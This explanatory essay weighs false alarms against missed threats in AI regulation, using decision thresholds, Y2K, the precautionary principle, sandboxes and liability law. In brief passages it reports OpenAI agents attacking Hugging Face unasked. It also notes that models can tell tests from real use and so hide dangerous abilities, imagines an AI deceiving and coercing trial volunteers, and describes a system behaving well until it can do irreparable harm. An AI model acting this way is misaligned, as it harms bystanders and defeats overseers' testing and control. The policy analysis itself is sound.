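# Who bears the cost of false alarms and missed threats in AI policy

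## The two ways an AI policy can be wrong

Governments and companies regularly have to decide whether to restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or let it go ahead, such as when they consider training a larger model, releasing one, selling the chips that models run on, or pausing development. They have to guess at a danger that nobody has measured well, and they can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is action against a threat that did not exist or was too small to justify the action. A *missed threat* is a failure to act against a real threat.

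*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) applies the statistical concepts of type I and type II errors to AI regulation. A regulator makes a type I error by blocking a harmless innovation and a type II error by allowing a harmful one.

| | The threat is real | The threat is absent, or too small to justify acting |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acts | Successful precaution: a company holds back a model that would have helped an amateur make a biological weapon, and repairs it before release. | False alarm: a regulator keeps a safe diagnostic model out of hospitals for two years. |
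| Nobody acts | Missed threat: a company releases a model, and criminals use it to shut down a power grid. | Justified restraint: a regulator lets a harmless translation model go on sale without a special review. |

Real cases fit these cells less neatly than the examples do, partly because action can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A useless rule against a real threat fits the description of the top left cell, yet people bear the burden of the rule and still suffer the harm.

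The cells also sort outcomes, and a sensible decision can have a bad outcome. A homeowner who insures against fire and never has one was not foolish to buy the insurance. Similarly, it can make sense to act on a fairly unlikely AI disaster if the disaster would cost far more than the precaution. The costs of the two errors determine the *action threshold*, the probability above which acting costs less on average than not acting.

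### Which threat?

Critics of the same decision can also disagree about whether it was a false alarm or a missed threat, depending on what they feared. Suppose a country halts the training of new models for a year. The models would have been harmless, but a rival country that kept training uses the year to build a decisive lead in cyberweapons. Someone who feared the models would call the halt a false alarm, while someone who feared the rival would call it a missed threat.

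*Racing* means speeding up AI development, or refusing to slow it, so that a rival does not build the technology first. A country that races against a rival that was never close has acted on a false alarm about the rival. If the system it rushed to build then escapes control, it has also missed the threat from the technology.

One document can express both fears. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, says that slowing AI down would probably be a good thing if it could be done effectively. It then warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up. These views are consistent, but "better safe than sorry" settles very little, since supporters and opponents of a slowdown can both invoke it.

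People who focus on one threat tend to count only one kind of error. Kaivanto collects examples from the long debate over the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. The most extreme form of the principle would require stopping an activity until science shows that the harm will not occur, whatever is lost by waiting. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, has argued nearly the opposite for AI, that speculative worries should not hold back concrete benefits. Kaivanto defends milder versions of both principles and shows that they are compatible, because each requires a full count of the losses from both kinds of error.

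That demand is hard to meet. The cost of a mistaken intervention depends on the intervention, so anyone estimating it has to specify what is being proposed, such as a month of testing or a permanent ban. Kaivanto also doubts that anyone can credibly estimate the costs of misjudging a general-purpose model, which has too many possible uses to list.

### The costs and the people who bear them

The financial costs are the easiest to see. A company that delays a model loses sales, and one that releases a dangerous model may leave other people to pay for the damage. Either mistake can also kill people. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about the cures, people will die because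 of a needless year of delay, though nobody can identify them in advance.

In the same essay, he also worries about the opposite error. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misbehaving AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Both figures are one executive's forecasts, with no published calculation behind them.

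Other losses have no price. A country can lose strategic position, meaning its military or economic standing against rivals. People can lose freedoms through either error, since strict rules limit who may build, study or buy the technology, while weak rules may let a government use AI to watch its whole population. Anthropic lists such surveillance among the harmful uses of more automated AI. There is no agreed way to weigh a year of medical progress against a strategic lead, and Kaivanto points out that adding up losses doesn't work at all for people who refuse such trade-offs on principle.

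The total also depends on *scope*, the set of people whose gains and losses are counted. Take a six-month delay to one powerful model. If the scope is one company, the main losses are revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. A national scope adds jobs, domestic security and the country's position abroad. A global scope adds patients the model might help and people it might harm in places that have no AI industry and no say in the decision. The widest scope also includes future generations, who would lose little from a six-month delay but would never exist if humanity went extinct.

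A narrow scope leaves out *external costs*, which are losses that fall on people who did not make the decision. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei notes that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets and that the economic damage was minimal. Still, Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run the agents. A false alarm can also have external costs, such as when a patient waits two more years for a treatment because of a rule someone else wrote.

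Three more terms come up constantly in this debate:

- A *frontier company* is one that trains the most capable AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI are examples.
- *Superintelligence* usually means AI that far exceeds the best human minds at almost all intellectual work. Officials can be looser with the word. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the US agency that controls exports, "super intelligence" describes chips and servers that already exist.
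- *Recursive self-improvement* is AI building better AI. In Anthropic's strict sense it requires a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and in June 2026 the company wrote that "we are not there yet". Amodei, writing in September, used the phrase for AI's growing share in building the next generation of models, and said it was starting to happen. The two statements are about different things.

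### Why the errors are hard to recognise afterwards

Suppose a company finds a flaw in a model, spends three months repairing it, and releases the model without incident. Outsiders see a delay and no disaster, just as they would have if the flaw had never mattered. The better a precaution works, the more it looks like a false alarm, which writers on disaster planning call the preparedness paradox. The paradox also gives a convenient defense to anyone who wasted money on a useless precaution, because an uneventful year can follow that too.

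The year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K, arose because programmers had for decades saved storage by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s engineers warned that many systems could fail at the same moment, and the worry spread from payroll software to the chips inside lifts, aircraft and factories. Very little broke on 1 January 2000, after the world had spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on checks and repairs, though the evidence for these estimates is thin.

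The Australian economist John Quiggin had predicted this in print. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money was wasted. His best evidence is that those who did little to prepare had few problems, if any. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem, as did many small businesses and schools in the countries that took it most seriously.

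Quiggin relies on evidence available before 2000 as well as on hindsight. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35 per cent of failures to occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000 as in 1999. No critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) examined the systems of Cambridge University, whose 150-odd departments, institutes and colleges resemble a broad sample of small and medium-sized firms. Three weeks before the new year, he reported no bug that would have done serious harm if ignored. For most systems, Quiggin would have preferred "fix on failure", which means repairing things when they break and reserving advance work for the few that cannot be allowed to stop.

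Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K services, drew the opposite conclusion. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists faults that engineers caught in time. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. A Swedish nuclear plant set its clocks forward as a test, and the computers shut down the reactor. About one in ten of Visa's card terminals could not handle cards expiring after 1999. Some faults still got through, even though the precautions cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Thomas reports 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries, and a hospital computer system that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

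Thomas and Quiggin disagree about why the latecomers escaped. Thomas thinks they benefited from work the early starters had already paid for. Suppliers had corrected their products for every customer, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. Quiggin answers that if waiting was cheap, Australia should have waited too. That is good advice for one country, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to pay for the tools.

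His comparison is also less clear-cut than it looks, because Italy did far more than nothing. Thomas quotes industry estimates that Italy spent $2.5 billion, or about $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. By that crude measure, Italy did half as much as the Americans.

Quiggin and Thomas disagree less on the substance than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed vigorous work, but in *Y2K*, a look back after 25 years, he mentions that a government body whose board he sat on was advised to check its microwave ovens too. Thomas accepts that people with something to sell exaggerated the threat, and says that some suppliers refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock. Most likely, Y2K was a successful precaution for systems such as missiles, reactors and card payments, and a false alarm for much else.

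Nobody knows how the money divides between the two. The Australian government's report on a national effort costing about 12 billion Australian dollars was 17 pages long and contained no cost-benefit analysis. According to a 2009 Slate article, the US Senate's final report did not examine in depth whether the money was well spent, and no other body had looked into it since.

Quiggin attributes this silence to blame. A manager who argued for fixing things only after they failed stood to gain little by being right, and risked a lawsuit if anything broke. A manager who overspent risked almost nothing, because a quiet New Year would look like success. Shareholders and taxpayers paid for the managers' decisions, which leaned towards false alarms. Decisions about AI may lean towards missed threats where a company keeps the revenue from an early release and the public bears much of the risk.

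AI will also be harder to judge than Y2K was. Engineers in 1998 could set a clock forward and watch what happened. AI developers have no equivalent test, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. People could also check the Y2K warnings on a known date and compare the results with those in Italy, which had done less to prepare. A worldwide *moratorium*, a halt that binds many actors by law or treaty, would leave no country outside it for comparison.

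### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Policymakers now have less time to find out which error they are making. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete on their own was doubling about every four months, down from seven, and by September Amodei judged that progress had sped up drastically since the summer. The four biggest AI labs backed his call to slow down within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), but The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. In November the US government acted on the other fear, that a rival would catch up, by extending its chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Exporters of advanced chips now also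 generally need a licence for five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

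## How the costs of the two errors set the point at which to act

People who don't know whether a threat is real can still compare the expected loss from each error. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the loss from a false alarm, and M the loss that acting would have avoided if the threat was real.

If nobody acts, people suffer the avoidable loss M with probability p, so doing nothing costs p × M on average. If someone acts, people suffer F with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × F on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

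p × M > (1 − p) × F

The right-hand side is F − p × F. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, and dividing by F + M gives the action threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold for acting is a 50% chance that the threat is real. If a missed threat costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. Doubling both costs doesn't change the threshold, because it depends only on their ratio.

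M is the amount the action saves, which is less than the whole damage if the action is costly or sometimes fails. Suppose a delay costs c whether or not the threat is real, and has a chance e of preventing a disaster of size L. Then F is c, M is e × L − c, and the threshold simplifies to c / (e × L). The threat must be ten times as probable to justify a precaution that works one time in ten as to justify one that always works.

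### One delay, three scopes

Suppose a company has finished a powerful model and could delay its release by six months to look for a dangerous flaw. Everyone agrees that the chance of such a flaw is 2% and that six months would be enough to find and fix it. All the numbers here are invented.

| Scope | F | M | Threshold | Average cost of delaying | Average cost of releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
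| Company | $10 billion | $50 billion | 17% | $9.8 billion | $1 billion |
| Country | $30 billion | $1 trillion | 2.9% | $29.4 billion | $20 billion |
| World | $60 billion | $10 trillion | 0.6% | $58.8 billion | $200 billion |

The company weighs its lost sales against the lawsuits and lost customers that would follow a disaster. Each wider scope adds the gains and losses of more people. From the first row to the last, the cost of a false alarm (F) grows sixfold and the cost of a missed threat (M) grows two-hundredfold.

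At a 2% risk, delay is worth it only if losses to the whole world are counted. The company and the government could both decide to release the model without misjudging the odds or lying to anyone, and most of the risk would fall on foreigners who had no part in the decision. If the company did delay, there would be a 98% chance that it had given up $10 billion for nothing, and foreigners would have no obligation to cover any of the loss.

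Counting losses to more people can also justify less caution. In another invented case, a model that reads medical scans has a 30% chance of a serious flaw. Delaying a sound model would cost the company $1 billion in sales, and releasing a flawed one would cost it $4 billion in lawsuits. The company's threshold for delay is therefore 20%, so it delays. If patients' losses are counted too, F, the cost of a needless delay, rises to $40 billion because tumours go undetected. M, the cost of releasing a flawed model, rises only to $20 billion because doctors would catch most of its mistakes. The threshold is then 67%, and the delay is a mistake. Critics of slow drug approval have long made this kind of argument.

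Whether counting more people raises or lowers the threshold for acting depends on the ratio of their false-alarm costs to their missed-threat costs. In the first case, the people added stood to lose $50 billion from a false alarm and $9,950 billion from a missed threat, so including them lowered the threshold. In the second, they stood to lose $39 billion from a false alarm and $16 billion from a missed threat, so including them raised it.

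### How evidence moves the decision

Decision-makers usually have some evidence about the threat, such as the results of a safety test. Kaivanto represents this evidence using signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about distinguishing signals from noise. A test might give each model a score, with dangerous models scoring higher on average. Scores vary, so some harmless models outscore some dangerous ones. The test's *discriminability*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the scores of harmless and dangerous models overlap completely, and the test is no better than a coin toss at telling them apart.

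The regulator should intervene when the evidence favours danger strongly enough:

(probability of this score if the threat is real) / (probability of this score if it is not) > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

Here p is the *base rate*, the probability of a threat before anyone sees the score. The right-hand side is the *expected cost ratio*, the expected cost of a false alarm divided by the expected cost of a missed threat. In the six-month example it is 9.8 for the company, 1.47 for the country and 0.29 for the world. Suppose a test result is five times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. It raises the probability of a flaw from 2% to about 9%, which is enough for the country to prefer a delay but well below the company's threshold of 17%. When costs to the whole world are counted, delay was already the better choice before the test, and only a result at least 3.4 times as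 likely from a harmless model would change that.

If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, the best cut-off has a simple formula. On a scale where harmless models average 0 and one standard deviation is 1, it is

x* = d′ / 2 + (1 / d′) × ln(expected cost ratio)

When the expected cost ratio is 1, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. A higher ratio moves it up, so the regulator needs a more alarming score before stepping in. Putting the invented numbers into this formula gives the share of models that each scope would hold back:

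| Scope | Weak test (d′ = 1): harmless models held back | Weak test: dangerous models held back | Strong test (d′ = 3): harmless models held back | Strong test: dangerous models held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.3% | 4% | 1% | 77% |
| Country | 19% | 55% | 5% | 91% |
| World | 77% | 96% | 14% | 97% |

With the weak test, a company counting its own losses would let nearly all models through, while someone counting the whole world's losses would stop nearly all of them. With the strong test, the two would mostly agree about dangerous models, even though their values haven't changed. Better tests can therefore settle part of what looks like a disagreement over whose losses matter.

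Scientists commonly use a fixed cut-off instead, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time whatever the stakes. With the weak test, this cut-off would catch about 26% of dangerous models. An official who asks for statistically significant proof of harm therefore accepts a particular trade-off between the two errors, perhaps without noticing. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a "patch" for this mismatch between scientific habit and the needs of policy. He also rejects the common advice to ignore any risk below some fixed probability, because whether a small probability matters depends on the costs and the quality of the evidence.

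### Precaution, innovation and the three zones

The precautionary principle has more than twenty versions, which treat F and M differently. The best-known weak version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, calls only for "cost-effective measures", which keeps F in the calculation.

In 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at a conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, signed a strong version of the precautionary principle. Their statement did not mention costs, and it put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, so developers pay for the studies and for the delay. Kaivanto points out that the most extreme version of the principle, which requires certainty that an activity is harmless, sets a higher standard of proof than criminal courts do. In the threshold formula, that version makes M infinite and the threshold zero.

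The innovation principle is newer, and a group of industrial companies, the European Regulation & Innovation Forum, has promoted it since 2013. The group wants EU institutions to assess and address the effect of every proposed rule on innovation. Some critics see the principle as a way for lobbyists to neutralise precaution. On a mild reading, regulators only have to count F in full, but a strict reading forbids any harm to innovation, which makes F infinite and the threshold 100%. Adam Thierer, an American advocate of "permissionless innovation", does not go as far as the strict reading. He would allow new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and deal with other problems later.

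The mild versions fit into one model, and Kaivanto divides its results into three zones by asking whether the evidence could still change the decision:

- In the red zone, a missed threat is so much costlier than a false alarm that almost any test score would lie above the cut-off. The regulator should intervene without waiting.
- In the green zone the costs are lopsided the other way, and the regulator should let the product through.
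- In the amber zone the evidence could tip the decision either way, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

What counts as "almost any" depends on how much surprise the regulator will tolerate. In one illustration, Kaivanto draws the edge of the red zone so that no more than about 0.4% of harmless cases would escape intervention. By that standard, a case turns red only when the expected cost of a missed threat is at least about 23 times that of a false alarm with the weak test, or about 250,000 times with the strong test. The world count in the six-month example, at 3.4 times, is amber with either test. So a threat can be serious, and the average costs can favour delay, without justifying a regulator's refusal to look at the evidence.

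A regulator that decides to wait must still choose whether the product is on the market while it monitors. The public bears the risk if the product is on sale, and the company and its would-be customers bear the delay if it isn't. The colour of the zone doesn't determine which of these groups should bear the burden.

At d′ = 0 the test carries no information, so the amber zone vanishes and the regulator must use the expected cost ratio alone. It intervenes if the ratio is below 1 and does not intervene if the ratio is above 1. This is the original threshold written differently. In the six-month example, the company and the country would get a green light and the world a red one.

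The same thing happens when evidence exists but the public doesn't believe it. People who distrust the scientists and the regulators act as if d′ were zero, so each group follows its own estimate of the costs. Kaivanto expects polarisation, with some people demanding an end to all restrictions on AI and others an end to AI innovation. These groups can disagree this much even if they agree on the probability of harm, because they may differ in whose losses they count.

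### Sandboxes and general-purpose models

A *regulatory sandbox* is a trial in which a company tests a new product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, usually for about six months and sometimes with temporary exemptions from the rules. Britain's financial regulator popularised the idea in 2016, and by 2024 there were 142 active sandboxes worldwide. That year, Britain's medicines regulator opened one called AI Airlock for AI medical devices intended for the National Health Service.

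In Kaivanto's model, a sandbox keeps the case out of the red zone because its small scale caps the damage a bad product can do. It also raises d′ because the regulator learns how the product behaves and how serious mistakes would be. If the trial goes badly, the company can redesign the product. Patients and customers in the trial still bear some risk, but far fewer people are exposed than after a full release.

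This works for a scan reader, because a regulator can list what it does and how it might fail. A regulator can't write such a list for a general-purpose model, because careless users will misuse it, criminals will look for uses its developer never considered, and people may combine it with other tools. Anyone who can run a copy on their own machine can also take it across a border. Kaivanto concludes that regulators can use sandboxes for particular applications of these models, but that sandboxes for the models themselves would need a different justification from his.

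In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose that a regulator either release an algorithm immediately or test it in a sandbox, then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society. A tax on harm does not, because developers and regulators hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who doesn't even know how developers will learn. In that case, the best worst-case guarantee comes from a fixed tax on risky research plus a hard limit on how much a developer may experiment, which the paper compares to a sandbox.

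These results don't remove Kaivanto's difficulty. A trial is useful to the extent that behaviour in it predicts behaviour outside it, and most uses of a general-purpose model fall outside the trial.

### When nobody knows the probability

Estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone vary widely. Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist at Resolution, a research nonprofit, and previously held that post at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a TIME essay, Irving (2026) puts the chance at about 50% but claims no precision. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance within 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% on another. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an Anthropic safety researcher's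 estimate for the next ten years. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, rejects the idea as a story that the AI industry has imposed.

For some decisions this spread hardly matters. If the threshold is 0.6%, estimates of 10% and 50% lead to the same action, and only people who side with Ball have a reason to object. But these forecasts cover the whole development of AI over many years, while p is the chance of the specific threat that the action would remove. Someone who accepts Irving's 50% may still see no point in delaying one translation model. And if nobody learns anything during a six-month halt, it may only delay the danger by six months, in which case M is close to zero however high p is.

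Nobody can assign a probability to a disaster that nobody has imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those that only God knows. They propose moving events out of the last group by writing detailed disaster stories and giving them to insurance underwriters, who estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme already does something like this. It once asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and specified the street corner and the wind speed.

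Analysts who rely on the historical record will set M too low. In the paper's simplest model, an imagined type of disaster happens at a yearly rate λ with an average loss ξ, and an analyst who doesn't speculate notices it with probability π. That analyst underestimates the expected yearly loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. In a hypothetical example, a disaster causes $1 trillion in losses and happens once every 200 years on average. An analyst with a 20% chance of noticing it underestimates the expected loss by $4 billion a year.

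Speculation can also overstate a threat, which Carpenter and colleagues call "hyperanxiety". They define a *red line event* as one whose expected cost would lead a regulator to ban or delay AI. If the writers and the underwriters both wildly overestimate such an event, speculation itself produces the false alarm, and an analyst who ignored their stories would have done better. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute a bad one. If only the writers are too anxious, sceptical underwriters can give an extravagant story a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want to keep writing and underwriting separate.

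Their model assumes that underwriters are calm, so it doesn't show that they would be sceptical. As the authors admit, it also can't check the underwriters' figures against a disaster that never happened. Underwriters who are too calm would cause missed threats rather than false alarms.

In the six-month example, suppose the true worldwide loss is $1 trillion but anxious experts have estimated it at $10 trillion. The correct threshold is then 5.7% instead of 0.6%, so delaying at a 2% probability is a false alarm that costs people around the world $60 billion.

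### Losses people refuse to trade

The formula also assumes that F and M are finite and that people will exchange one for the other. Some people hold *protected values*, which no compensation can outweigh. A person may think no sum of money could justify the extinction of a single species, and others feel the same way about human extinction or living under permanent surveillance. Such values violate the *continuity axiom* of decision theory. Under this axiom, if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B. If C violates a person's protected value, that person will refuse every gamble that includes C, however small its probability.

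If only one error threatens a protected value, the right choice is to avoid that error, whatever the other error costs. AI policy is harder because both errors can threaten such a value. A person who assigns infinite cost to both extinction and tyranny has to divide infinity by infinity, which gives no threshold for acting. Kaivanto observes that infinite costs lead to clear choices within each like-minded group but contradictory choices across groups. He also concedes that opposing interests will dispute the finite costs, so his model works better as a way to organise an argument than as a formula for regulators to follow.

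Even people who accept trade-offs may object to adding up losses in dollars. When losses are measured by what people would pay to avoid them, the poor get less weight because they can pay less. The world row of the example includes everyone but may not count them equally.

### Waiting for evidence when harm is irreversible

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if the evidence arrives in time. Irving doubts it will. He argues that we can't expect to resolve several basic disputes about AI's future and safety "until it's too late to change course". He thinks decisions over the next two to ten years will determine whether humanity survives, and he wants a pause now. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, tests on today's models have a low d′ for the models that matter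 most, and d′ may rise only after people have built those models.

This is a good argument against staying in the amber zone, but it doesn't show whether to choose red or green. When no useful evidence is coming, the choice again depends on whether p exceeds F / (F + M). At Irving's 50%, a pause is worth it whenever M is greater than F, so his critics have to dispute either the 50% estimate or the claim that a pause would prevent much of the loss.

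Irreversibility raises M further, because a wrong decision that can't be undone also removes the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of that chance *option value*, and in 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to wilderness, which a country can develop next year but can't restore afterward. Kaivanto adds option value to the cost of a missed threat. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply similar reasoning to governments. They argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want radical efforts to keep regulatory options open, because technology often moves faster than the law. But delay can also do irreversible harm, for example when a patient dies during it.

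Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to have disastrous uses. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to the new one, which grows faster. The damage from a disaster is proportional to the new technology's power, and a sector that has already switched may be unable to go back. As time passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that there won't be one. If they start with a 10% belief in a disaster that would arrive at a rate of 10% a year (both figures are invented), the belief falls to about 4% after ten years without a disaster and 1.5% after twenty.

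A sector should switch when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is today's gain. Q_O and Q_N measure the quality of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. It is the product of the current estimated probability of a disaster (μ), the rate at which it would arrive (λ), the chance that the sector can't switch back (η) and the value of everything lost afterwards. That value is the old technology's future output plus a stream of net damage, where δ is the damage rate. People discount the future at rate ρ, and g_O and g_N are the two growth rates.

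The best path is gradual adoption, in which the safest sectors switch first and more dangerous ones follow as μ, the estimated probability of disaster, falls. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption speeds up only once people are almost sure that no disaster is coming.

Surprisingly, faster growth in a new technology can justify adopting it more slowly. Suppose people discount the future at 5% a year and the technology grows at 2%. The formula divides the yearly net damage by 0.03, the difference between the two rates, which multiplies the damage by about 33. At 4% growth, the multiplier is 100. Faster growth also makes the far future so valuable that a short delay loses little by comparison. Early on, faster growth can still speed up adoption because the new technology pulls ahead sooner, but after some date the precautionary effect outweighs this.

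Two of the model's assumptions favour waiting. The first is that people learn about the danger equally fast however many sectors adopt the technology, so they learn as much by waiting as by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can often spot misuses before a technology spreads widely. That seems plausible for disinformation, but less so for dangers that appear only at scale, or only in AI models more capable than any yet built, where a decade without incident would be little reassurance. The second assumption is that there is one representative household that lives forever, so nobody dies waiting for a cure. Nick Bostrom designed his model of when to build superintelligence to account for such deaths.

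The household also bears every loss, which real companies do not. When firms pay for only part of the damage, they adopt the technology too fast, and they may adopt it in the wrong order, since the most harmful uses can be the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which may be disastrous for democracy but lucrative for social media platforms. Taxes tailored to each sector would correct both problems. If a government can't tailor taxes this way, it can help by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

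Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making companies liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them in advance in many scenarios. Liability makes a company bear costs that would otherwise fall on others. If the company in the six-month example had to pay the country's full $1 trillion loss, its threshold would fall from 17% to 1%, and it would delay at a 2% probability. That would be too cautious for the country, which has a threshold of 2.9%, because the company would pay for all the damage but keep only a third of the benefit of a timely release. In practice, too little caution is more likely, because hardly any company could pay $1 trillion. A company that goes bankrupt pays only what it has, so its owners have little reason to consider losses beyond that.

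## What one company counts when it decides whether to slow down

An AI company that delays a harmless model bears much of the loss itself. Suppose it puts off a release by three months for extra safety checks, and a competitor launches a new model a week later. According to a Chinese analysis from September 2026, 华尔街见闻's *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停*, developers would start building on the competitor's model, business customers would leave and investors would lose confidence. Researchers who want to work on the best models might leave too. The article describes an industry in which everyone sincerely hopes for a collective slowdown but nobody wants to go first.

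If the company releases a dangerous model instead, the law limits how much of the damage other people can recover from it.

### Limited liability

Under *limited liability*, a company's shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. Legislatures spread the rule in the nineteenth century so that people could invest in railways and factories without risking their homes. People the company injures can claim its assets, but usually not the shareholders' savings. The economist Steven Shavell called the resulting lack of caution the "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

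A company's own loss from a missed threat, M, can't exceed its total value, so its action threshold, F / (F + M), has a minimum. If a needless delay would cost a tenth of the company's value, the threshold can't fall below 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%, even if the disaster would kill millions of people. For a start-up that would go bankrupt if it delayed, the minimum is 50%. In the six-month example above, the threshold for the whole world was 0.6%.

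Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest offering on record. Even this sum would cover less than a twelfth of the country's $1 trillion loss in that example.

The formula leaves out that human extinction would kill the company's executives too, which gives them a personal reason to avoid it, apart from the company's finances. But each executive's life is only one of more than eight billion that would be lost, and no court would be left to order compensation for the rest.

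### Making the company pay for harm to others

American courts mostly judge accidents by *negligence*, which means a victim has to show that the company was careless. Amodei wants to keep this kind of rule alongside new safety laws, and says AI companies should be responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that took reasonable care and caused a disaster anyway would owe nothing, so the victims would bear that risk.

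*Strict liability* makes a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts already apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with explosives. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI the same way. The company would then have to consider risks that a court might never notice, including the risk of building the system at all.

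Strict liability alone doesn't help with a disaster so large that nobody can collect the damages. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer couldn't have been confident that a system capable of this behavior would fail in such a limited way, so a court would make the developer pay for the larger risk as well as the illness.

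An invented example shows how large the payments would have to be. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, for which the company could pay almost nothing. The expected loss is $1 billion. If there is also a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss, the company would have to pay $10 billion for each near miss to bear the whole expected loss. If the near miss did $100 million of actual harm, the award would be a hundred times the harm. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the harm would be constitutional. If near misses were ten times rarer, the company would have to pay $100 billion for each one, and collecting the money would again be a problem.

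A jury would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about it. If the jury's estimate were far too high, the company and its customers would pay for a danger that was never there. The scheme also depends on near misses that courts can punish. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one sort of warning, but if a system behaved well until it could do irreparable damage, courts would have nothing to punish beforehand.

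Weil would therefore also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that tests show are more dangerous. Insurers collect premiums before anything goes wrong, so charging careless developers more would give them a reason to be careful from the start. Insurance would also let victims collect even if the developer goes bankrupt.

Nuclear power is the best-known precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, now $500 million per site, and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more. Together these provide about $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability, so the public still bears the risk of damage beyond that amount.

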